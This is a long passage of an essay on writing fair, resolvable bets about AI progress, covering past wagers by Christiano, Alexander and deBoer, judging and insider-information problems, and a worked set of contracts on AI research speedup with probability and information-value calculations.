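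In the same July comment, Christiano wrote detailed rules for settling the bet. An AI counted as built before the contest if its software and computer cluster existed and someone had chosen which system to run. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and report whichever won gold. This rule matters because a system with a 3% chance of gold would win at least once in 100 independent tries about 95% of the time. But a company could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule picked the answer, and a hundred different companies could each try.

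He doubted that most of these cases would come up, and they didn't. But he wrote the rules alone, three and a half years after the bet. If the 2025 result had been closer, each of his choices would have looked like an attempt to win.

He also said that if it was unclear whether human graders would have given an AI enough points, he would settle at his probability that they would have. Other bettors could do the same with money. A judge who thinks yes is 70% likely to be right could give 70% of the pot to the yes side and 30% to the other. The bettors then have less reason to fight over a borderline case, because a small change in the judge's opinion moves only a small amount of money.

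### The image-model bet

Bettors who agree on a bet's wording sometimes still need someone to decide whether an event satisfies it. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Scott Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this, but his reader Vitor thought it might be as hard as building general intelligence.

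Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a $100 bet that Alexander and his opponent made in June 2022 on five image prompts. One prompt was for a stained-glass-style picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On 1 June 2025, they would run each prompt ten times through the best model they could access, chosen by Alexander. He would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right "in every particular". If they disagreed, Gwern would judge.

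Three months later Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. But the terms called for a test on one day in 2025 and had no rule for a model that would not draw people, as Imagen would not. Alexander replaced the people with robots and accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. PARTI, another Google model, passed two prompts and got a third right on its eleventh picture, but the limit was ten.

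Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, showed the Imagen pictures to ten raters. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. They split five to five on the best llama picture. The llama was supposed to have a bell on its tail, and some raters doubted that the globe on its rear was a bell. None of them accepted any picture of the farmer. Surge ruled that only the cat had clearly passed and that the bet should stay open, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

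| Date | Model | Who scored it | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| Soon afterwards | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| About the same time | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong reader | 4 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 |

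The LessWrong reader's score comes from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, which used four pictures per prompt instead of ten and still reported one more success than Alexander did.

The gaps between scorers are as large as some of the gaps between models, because a small difference in strictness can greatly change the chance of passing. Suppose a lenient judge would accept 7% of a model's pictures for any prompt and a strict judge 3%, so that they disagree about one picture in 25. With ten independent pictures per prompt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52% for the lenient judge and 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% for the strict one. The chance of passing at least three of five prompts is then about 53% for the lenient judge and 12% for the strict one.

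When a judge decides a bet, forecasters have to predict the judge's standards as well as the technology. Success in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) depended on whether the images satisfied Edwin Chen, who ran Surge. The community forecast was 90%, but the answer was no, which gives a Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen complained that most of the basketballs looked more orange than red.

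On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o passed all five prompts on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. Gwern was willing to call the ball in one picture red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Even if he had rejected that picture, Alexander would still have had four successful prompts, one more than he needed.

Vitor conceded but complained about Alexander's conduct. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander had adjusted the terms, announced an early victory, retracted it and announced the final one, all without consulting Vitor. In his account of the win, Alexander had said they both agreed to the change to robots. Alexander accepted the complaint and apologized. The early claim did little harm here, but if a bet has a market attached, a premature announcement can move the price.

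In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered this kind of prompt. He thought companies could have trained on the bet's prompts, which had been public for three years. Alexander replied that 4o also did well on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus quickly found harder ones that it failed, such as a stage with a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. If the bettors had given Gwern five more prompts to keep secret until 2025, nobody could have raised the objection about training.

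### Seventeen official numbers

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer who thinks predictions about AI are wildly exaggerated, published *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, in which he offered to bet that the economy would still look normal three years later. Astral Codex Ten gives the stake as $5,000 and the payment date as 14 February 2029. DeBoer chose official economic statistics because, as Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy*, they are "more-or-less objective and measurable", while nobody has a scientific definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

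Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander* reproduces all 17 conditions. DeBoer would lose if even one of them failed.

| Area | What must be true on 14 February 2029 |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%. At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force. No Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) occupational category has lost 50% or more of its jobs. |
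| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Productivity outside farming has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% in total. |
| Prices and markets | The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level. Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year. |
| Companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35%. The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value. |
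| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35%, and combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers by no more than 45%. The real median wage in computer and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60%. Graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who stopped at high school. |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one person has it all) is below 0.60. The top 1% get less than 35% of income, and the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth. Median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean. |

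The offer gives the BLS as the source for four conditions and no source for the other 13. This hardly matters for unemployment or inflation, since it's clear which number to look up. The date is more of a problem, because the US Census Bureau normally publishes household income for a given year the following September, so the latest figure available on 14 February 2029 would be for 2027.

Traders on Manifold soon found a worse ambiguity in the phrase "BLS occupational category". One assumed it meant the broad groups, such as healthcare support. Another said the BLS manual uses "category" for something narrower, and suggested interpreters and translators as an occupation where AI might halve employment. The government's classification has 23 major groups and roughly 800 detailed occupations. Suppose each category, on either reading, has an independent 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in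 three years. The chance that at least one does, which would lose deBoer the bet, is about 2% with 23 groups and 55% with 800 occupations.

Prices on Manifold fit this worry. *Will the US economy still be normal*, which prices each condition separately, put this one at 71%, below the productivity limit at 78% and the GDP range at 86%. The market on all 17 conditions together stood at 61%.

The thresholds also fit poorly with what the bet was meant to test. GDP could grow by 10.5% a year without breaking its own limit, although growth much above 6% would probably break the 20% limit on productivity. Growth of 6% a year would be extraordinary for the United States and good evidence for a gradual takeoff, yet deBoer would win. He might lose if translators lost half their jobs and nothing else changed.

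### Alexander's answer

Alexander didn't take the offer. According to TBPN's interview with deBoer, *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander asked for ten years instead of three, and the two hadn't settled on terms. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. He argued that if people really believed what they said about AI and jobs, 18% unemployment shouldn't seem like much to bet on.

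That is a reasonable challenge to someone who predicts mass unemployment within a few years, and deBoer had in mind Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Alexander's own forecasts are slower. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than three years after it reaches that point. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%, and even then the second step might not be complete until 2030, after deBoer's deadline. A ten-year bet suits these forecasts much better than a three-year one. Alexander might still have won on a technicality, but Manifold's odds were 61% for deBoer, so a bet at even stakes would have favored deBoer.

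DeBoer's conditions also ignore causes. US unemployment reached about 15% in 2020 because of the pandemic, so he needed limits loose enough to allow for a disaster unrelated to AI. Under Christiano's 2021 offer to Yudkowsky, economic growth counted only if both men felt that it came from automation and not from something like recovery after a pandemic. This excludes irrelevant events, but it lets the loser avoid conceding by saying that the growth doesn't feel to him like the result of automation.

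For most bettors, one number with a known source is better than 17. The discussion that led to *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* included a draft clause of that kind, on whether the average of the monthly US unemployment rates for 2027, as reported by FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, would be above 8%. Such a clause should also specify how to calculate the average if a month is missing, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 due to that year's government shutdown.

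### Evidence that only the company has

Google announced Imagen in May 2022, the month before Alexander and Vitor made their bet. Alexander needed another three months to find someone at Google who could run his prompts, and he came to think the model had probably been good enough all along. Surge's raters disagreed about how good it was. Either way, a Google employee could have tested the five prompts on the day of the bet and known far more than either bettor.

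Outsiders in this position depend on the company's goodwill. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* describes how Alexander "went around begging" until an employee got permission and ran the prompts as written. When Marcus suggested that Google had tricked him, Alexander strongly defended the company because he was grateful that it sometimes answered amateurs. The employee seems to have been honest. But a company that expects a bad result can refuse to run the prompts, so the results that reach the public will tend to be good.

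Christiano's rules for the Olympiad set defaults for missing evidence. If a company wouldn't reveal how long its AI had run, and the design seemed to benefit from huge amounts of computing power, he would assume the AI had exceeded the time limit. If the company reported its attempt within a week of the contest, he would trust that it hadn't adjusted the system after failing. A longer delay would make him more suspicious.

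If a bet resolves as "no" when no evidence is published, the odds should account for the chance that the evidence stays private. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that some laboratory will double the speed of its research by a given date, and an 80% chance that it would publish the evidence if it did. Her chance of winning is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, because she loses if the laboratory doubles its speed but doesn't publish the evidence. The bettors could instead let a judge estimate what happened inside the laboratory, but the outcome would then depend partly on the judge's opinion of the company.

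Secrecy also lets staff trade on information the public lacks. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed two suspicious cases from prediction markets on other subjects. One trader won more than $400,000 by betting $32,000 just before the secret operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Another made about $70,000 on the Nobel Peace Prize, apparently after finding an early draft of the announcement in a nonpublic part of the prize's website. Employees of AI companies have similar opportunities because they see test scores before the public does, and some know when a model will come out.

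Insider trades move the price towards the truth, which helps people who only read the price but hurts anyone on the other side of the trade. Some insiders can also change the outcome. A manager who has bet that no model will pass a test by June could delay a release until July. One reader pointed out that careful insiders would avoid spectacular wins and make 5% or 10% at a time on unsurprising decisions, which hardly anyone would notice. If so, the cases that become public mostly involve careless insiders.

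A ban on betting with unpublished information is hard to enforce on a platform that takes anonymous bets and pays in cryptocurrency. It is much easier to enforce between two named people, who can each declare in writing any such information they have about the question and agree to forfeit if the declaration turns out to be false.

### Choosing a judge

A single named judge is cheap and quick, and can deal with situations the bettors didn't foresee. Gwern settled the image bet with a short message. But one person can become unavailable. In late 2024, Alexander wanted Chen to score Imagen 3 and couldn't reach him. Bettors should name a deputy and set a deadline for the ruling.

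A panel evens out differences in how strict its members are, but it needs an odd number of members to avoid ties. It also helps if the panel doesn't know which side a ruling would favour. When Surge compared pictures from Imagen and DALL-E, its raters didn't know which model had made which. A judge in a bet on AI could similarly score work by humans and machines without knowing which was which.

Large prediction markets can't have two bettors choose a friend to judge the result. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputed results. An Astral Codex Ten reader had a friend who tried this work and concluded that buying control of the vote would cost far less than the bets that depended on it were worth. The friend also thought that a few people held most of the tokens, and that one with about a quarter of them was dishonest. This is one person's second-hand account,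 but the weakness it describes is real. If $10 million buys enough votes to decide $50 million of bets, someone with a large enough position could profit by buying the ruling. Another reader, who trades as a hobby, thought Kalshi settled its markets much better and wrote better rules.

Good rules matter more than the voting system when an event partly fits the question. In February 2026 a lapse in funding closed only the US Department of Homeland Security. By one account, Kalshi treated this as a government shutdown, while traders on Polymarket came to expect the opposite because Polymarket's rule depended on a notice from the federal personnel office. People who thought they had made the same bet on both sites could win one and lose the other.

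AI models can now read long contracts and large amounts of evidence in seconds, and would make cheap judges. The AI 2027 team's bet with Kulveit already allows AI judges on its panel. But bias is a stronger objection to AI judges in bets on AI than in bets on anything else. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, quotes Robin Hanson's warning that whenever AI takes charge of something important, powerful people may press its makers to slant it. A model ruling on whether its own developer has sped up research would have a more direct conflict of interest. Models may also share an unintended bias. When a bot running on Claude Opus 4.6 argued on Manifold that deBoer should be an 85–90% favourite, a trader remarked that AI models consistently seem to expect little disruption from AI.

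Bettors can reduce these risks by agreeing on the question in advance, asking models from several competing companies, and publishing the answers. A human should still make the ruling. Mowshowitz suggests something similar for juries, where people could consult AI and overrule it, but only deliberately. If Yudkowsky is right about how takeoff ends, nobody should rely on an AI judge for a bet that settles near the end of takeoff.

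Early concession needs no judge if only the person who would lose can end the bet. Alexander's 2022 announcement and the Manifold rule accepting either man's acknowledgement both let the side that would gain end it.

Bets on benchmarks need a fallback because the owners can change or withdraw a benchmark, and companies can stop reporting scores. The bettors can save a copy of the questions and the grading program, name the version they mean, and agree who will run it if nobody else does. Christiano did something similar when he named a substitute for the hardest Olympiad problem. He would have preferred to pick the hardest one after seeing the exam paper, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Although the procedure may give a slightly silly answer, both sides accepted it before they knew whom it would help.

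### A model clause

Suppose Ana expects AI to raise American productivity sharply by 2029, and Ben doesn't. They could write:

1. Measure: output per hour worked in the US nonfarm business sector, averaged over the year. Ana wins if the 2029 average is at least 15% above the 2026 average. Otherwise Ben wins. The cause of the change doesn't matter.
2. Source: the BLS report *Productivity and Costs*. Both averages must come from the same edition.
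3. Date: the first edition that gives an average for the whole of 2029. Later revisions change nothing.
4. Fallback: if the BLS hasn't published a comparable figure by 31 December 2030, the bettors use the OECD's figures for US GDP per hour worked, with the same threshold. If the OECD has none by 30 June 2031, the bet is cancelled and each side keeps its stake.
5. Judge: Cara, or Dev if Cara hasn't ruled within 30 days of a request. The judge decides which figures items 1 to 4 refer to. If something happens that they don't cover, the judge may cancel the bet but may not invent a new test.
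6. Early end: only the bettor who would lose can end the bet early, by conceding in writing. Neither announces a result before the judge rules or the other concedes.

A 15% rise in three years is about 4.8% a year. TBPN gives productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025 and an average of 1.4% over the past decade. Three years at the 2025 rate would produce only about 8%, so Ana needs productivity to grow much faster than it has recently.

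The rule about using a single edition prevents disputes over revised data. Suppose the 2029 figure is first reported as 15.5% above the 2026 figure, and the BLS then raises its 2026 figure by 1%. The increase falls to about 14.4%. Without the rule, Ana could cite the old official figure for 2026 and Ben the new one.

Under Item 1, Ana could win even if AI had nothing to do with the rise in productivity. Productivity can rise in a recession, for example, if employers lay off their least productive workers first. Ana and Ben could ask Cara to decide how much of the rise came from AI, but economists would disagree about that for years. Ben would do better to accept the productivity figure and ask for slightly better odds to cover the risk.

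The fallback isn't a perfect match either, because GDP per hour includes farms and government, where output per hour may grow more slowly, so Ana could ask for a lower threshold in item 4. For a bet on an AI benchmark, items 2 and 4 would need to include the saved copy of the test and the name of whoever will run it. Ana and Ben would also each have to declare whether they had seen any unpublished scores.

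## A worked set of bets on AI research speeding up

Ana and Ben's productivity clause would settle in 2030, too late for the current debate. In late 2026, forecasters disagree about whether AI that does AI research will set off a rapid acceleration in 2027 and 2028, or whether limited computing power, slow experiments and slow adoption will hold it back.

### The case for a rapid acceleration

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings from 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Part of its evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the acceleration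 was about 2 times. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, converted this into an AI research speedup of 1.7, meaning that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. (This fits taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that high by November was under 4% in the most aggressive version of the group's model. In February the group had graded research speedup at 17% of the pace in AI 2027. If METR is right, research speedup is now five months ahead of that scenario.

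All the forecast's authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give different dates. Extending self-reported productivity gains exponentially gives mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7, has a median of February 2027.

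Christiano has also become more alarmed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, in a podcast related to his Hinton Lectures in November, said AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. If a takeover came that soon, it would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own four-year test, because world output is growing by about 3% a year and would not have time to double first. But METR's estimate also resembles his 2021 prediction that AI would make research about twice as fast before it did anything more drastic. So far, his prediction about research is holding up better than his prediction about the economy.

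The third piece of evidence is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of its models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70 and says AI could conceivably bring a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself "as soon as 2027".

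In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the recent one.

### Other explanations

OpenAI attributes the recent drop in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although it says AI has made meaningful design contributions to its newest models. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) goes further, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power it already had. On this account, the loss trend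 would bend the same way without any help from AI, and the drop should slow once the backlog of research runs out.

Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

METR's figure also depends on the choice of models and measures. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew the chart of Anthropic's scores using different sets of models. He thinks the data fit a one-time jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures but none on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. One possible reason is that companies haven't recently focused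 training on working under those conditions.

Outsiders can't check METR's 80% figure either, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

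Almost everyone was too cautious, though. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's lowest figure of 1.3 is right and AI caused 80% of the change, the speedup is about 1.2, which is inside Greenblatt's range. METR's uncertainty therefore includes speedups that match his forecast as well as ones far above it.

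### The bottleneck argument

Steve Newman's objection to AI 2027 rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work *s* times and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. The 250-fold speedup that Newman drew from the scenario's forecast would require the untouched part to be no more than 0.4% of the original work. Newman doubts that research has so few slow parts. Experiments need chips and time, people have to decide what to try, and a large training run can't finish overnight.

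Anthropic's figures show how strong this effect could be. In informal polls, staff using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that is accurate and the company as a whole is working 1.7 times as fast, the result is the same as if AI sped up 45% of the work 12-fold and left the rest unchanged. Even infinitely fast AI on that 45% would make the company only 1.8 times as fast.

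This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Staff had reported about half that gain a few months earlier, so they had much weaker help for most of the year that METR measured. Self-reports are also unreliable, and in July METR (2026) noted that a large increase in lines of code is hard to translate into research productivity. If the true gain is 4-fold, the share of the work that AI speeds up comes out higher, at 55%, and the ceiling rises to 2.2. More importantly, the share can grow if AI takes over the choice of experiments as well as the coding, and better experiments need less computing power for the same progress.

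METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This answers the simplest version of the bottleneck argument, but it doesn't show that computing power for experiments will stay plentiful.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the same holds at full scale, an AI with clever ideas about model design would be working on the smaller source of past gains, though it could also learn to produce better data.

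In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes a sceptical case based on the length of work tasks AI can finish inside OpenAI and Google, measured by the time a human would need. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's benchmark chart would predict. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail, while METR's November report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined.

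### Terms common to all the contracts

Ana expects rapid acceleration and Ben expects bottlenecks. They reuse the judge, deputy and concession rule from the productivity clause and add two terms.

The published forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so Ana and Ben cancel any unsettled contract if a law, or a written agreement between at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, halts or caps the training of more capable models for at least 90 days. Such a slowdown is realistic, since Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September and OpenAI proposes common limits based on loss. Ana and Ben also bar anyone with unpublished results from these companies from betting.

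| Contract | "Yes" wins if | Source | Settles by | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | OpenAI's lowest reported loss for a model trained by the end of 2027 is at least 0.10 below the lowest in its November 2026 record, on the same data | OpenAI | 31 March 2028 | Ordinary stakes |
| Speedup | AI makes progress at Anthropic at least 4 times as fast at some point in 2027 | METR's central estimate | 30 June 2028 | Prepaid |
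| Open-weight lag | The best open-weight model is further behind at the end of 2027 than a year earlier, by at least four months | Epoch Capabilities Index | 31 March 2028 | Public forecasts, no money |
| Revenue | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2027 is at least 4 times that of a year earlier | Epoch AI's revenue data | 30 June 2028 | Ordinary stakes |
| Productivity | US output per hour outside farming averages at least 8% more in 2028 than in 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 30 June 2029 | Prepaid |
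| Conditional | The productivity contract pays, given that the speedup contract did | Both sources above | 30 June 2029 | Prepaid once the condition is met |

If a source publishes nothing comparable by the settlement date, the bettors cancel that contract and return the stakes.

### Why these thresholds

**Loss.** From late November 2026 to the end of 2027, loss would fall by about 0.024 at the pace of 2022–2025 and by about 0.17 at the pace since February. A fall of 0.10 is about halfway between. Using the change since November avoids an argument about which model set the starting point. Microsoft has already run one of its own models on the same data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819, so another company can produce a comparable figure only if OpenAI allows it.

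**Speedup.** The threshold for a new bet should lie outside METR's present range of 1.3 to 3, so that nobody wins just because METR revises its estimate of the past. A threshold of 2 would have been natural in the summer, because Anthropic had promised extra security and monitoring once AI let it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached that point, but by November METR's best guess for Anthropic's total pace was already about 2.

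A speedup of 4 also falls between the results of two ways of extending the trend. One of the AI Futures Project's calculations puts the speedup at 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If it keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, it will reach 2.7 by November 2027. But the project's August forecast extrapolated coding gains by assuming that the part above 1 grows exponentially. In the calculation above, that part grew from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5 in six months. Another year at that rate would bring it to 8.6, for a speedup of 9.6.

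The bet has to specify how to combine the total speedup with AI's share of it. Suppose METR reports that progress is five times as fast and that AI caused 80% of the change. On a logarithmic scale, the speedup from AI is 5^0.8 ≈ 3.6, and Ana loses. Taking 80% of the increase instead gives 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, and she wins. Ana and Ben choose the logarithmic method because it reproduces the published 1.7.

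They did not bet directly on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, though a forecast for it exists. The definition of such a researcher depends on which of two research teams a company would choose, and no company will have to make that choice.

The speedup contract is prepaid because some people on Ana's side doubt that money will be useful afterwards. Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Suppose the agreed price is 40% on a $1,000 contract. Ben gives Ana $600 now. If METR's figure reaches 4, she keeps it. Otherwise, she repays $1,000 plus interest.

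**Open-weight lag** is the time since a closed public model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. Months are a better measure than points because faster progress widens the gap in points even if the lag stays the same. On Anthropic's index, a six-month lag equaled about 8 points at the old rate of progress and equals about 15 at the new one.

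**Revenue.** Revenue should rise if AI becomes much more useful and customers adopt it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could come from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If they started with $20 billion and $5 billion and grew 3.5-fold and 10-fold every year, their combined revenue would grow 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth had sped up.

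The threshold of 4 is close to the longer trend. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) cited Epoch AI data showing revenue of about $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year. Extending that trend gives about $100 trillion by the end of 2031, close to the size of today's world economy, so growth has to slow eventually, and a missed threshold could mean only that the slowdown has started. Revenue has also been one of AI 2027's better predictions. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, the leading companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted figure when the scenario's writers first graded it, and later passed the prediction.

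**Productivity.** An 8% rise in two years is about 3.9% a year. At the 2025 rate of 2.7%, productivity would rise by 5.5% in two years. The threshold is low enough that the early part of a gradual takeoff could reach it, but layoffs in a recession could also produce part of the rise.

The conditional bet separates people who expect a research speedup to spread quickly into the economy from those who expect it to stay inside the laboratories until much later. This is close to the original disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The other contracts mostly separate people who expect an acceleration from people who don't. People can take the conditional bet without believing the speedup will happen.

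### The odds

The table gives probabilities for three views. "Boom" expects an acceleration that soon shows up in the economy, "lab-first" expects one that has little effect outside AI companies for some time, and "bottleneck" expects a modest speedup that levels off. The numbers are illustrative, although a published forecast anchors the 60%.

| Contract | Boom | Lab-first | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
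| Loss | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| Speedup | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Open-weight lag | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Revenue | 60% | 45% | 25% |
| Productivity | 34% | 13% | 7% |
| Productivity, given speedup | 50% | 15% | 20% |

The 60% comes from assuming that "probably in 2027" means a 55% chance of a superhuman AI researcher, and that METR would report a fourfold speedup in 90% of the cases where one arrives and in 25% of the rest. The chance of a yes is then 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.25 ≈ 61%. Mowshowitz puts a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. At 45%, the same method gives him about a 54% chance of a yes. Despite their public disagreement, he and the AI Futures Project would learn almost nothing by betting on this question, about 0.01 bits on average, which is less than the Olympiad wager yielded.

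The productivity row is calculated from the speedup row and the last row. The calculation assumes that, without a fourfold speedup, productivity passes the threshold 10% of the time on the boom and lab-first views and 5% of the time on the bottleneck view. For the boom view, the result is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. Bettors should do this calculation before signing, since people often state a conditional probability that doesn't fit their other numbers.

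With the expected-information formula from the Olympiad case, the speedup contract yields

0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.15) + 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.85) ≈ 1.20 − 0.43 = 0.77 bits

if boom or lab-first is right and the rival view is bottleneck. If bottleneck is right, it yields 0.62 bits the other way. It does nothing to separate boom from lab-first, since both say 60%.

The loss contract does much worse:

0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.45) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.55) ≈ 0.446 − 0.262 ≈ 0.18 bits.

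Someone who expects bottlenecks can still expect loss to keep falling for a while, because OpenAI may still have a backlog of human research and spare computing power to use. This is why the bottleneck column has 45% for loss and only 15% for speedup.

### Attacking the set

The contract on the open-weight lag is the weakest, because the event it should detect could push the lag either way. Suppose Anthropic builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and keeps it private. The best public model then stops improving while open-weight developers catch up, so the measured lag shrinks just as the real lead becomes very large. This is already happening on a small scale, since METR examined three internal models that were better than anything Anthropic had released. Ana and Ben could instead bet on how far open-weight models lag behind internal ones, but then they would depend on companies to reveal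 the gap. Making this contract a forecast without money limits the damage.

Loss has a better source but misses a large part of what makes models useful. Companies first pretrain a model to predict text, then teach it tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), includes Anthropic's own loss curve and points out that loss doesn't reflect this second stage. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

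| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

AI could therefore speed up research through better reinforcement learning while Ana loses the bet on loss. She could also win that bet without AI speeding up research. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so training on more code of the same kind could lower the figure without making the model much better at anything else.

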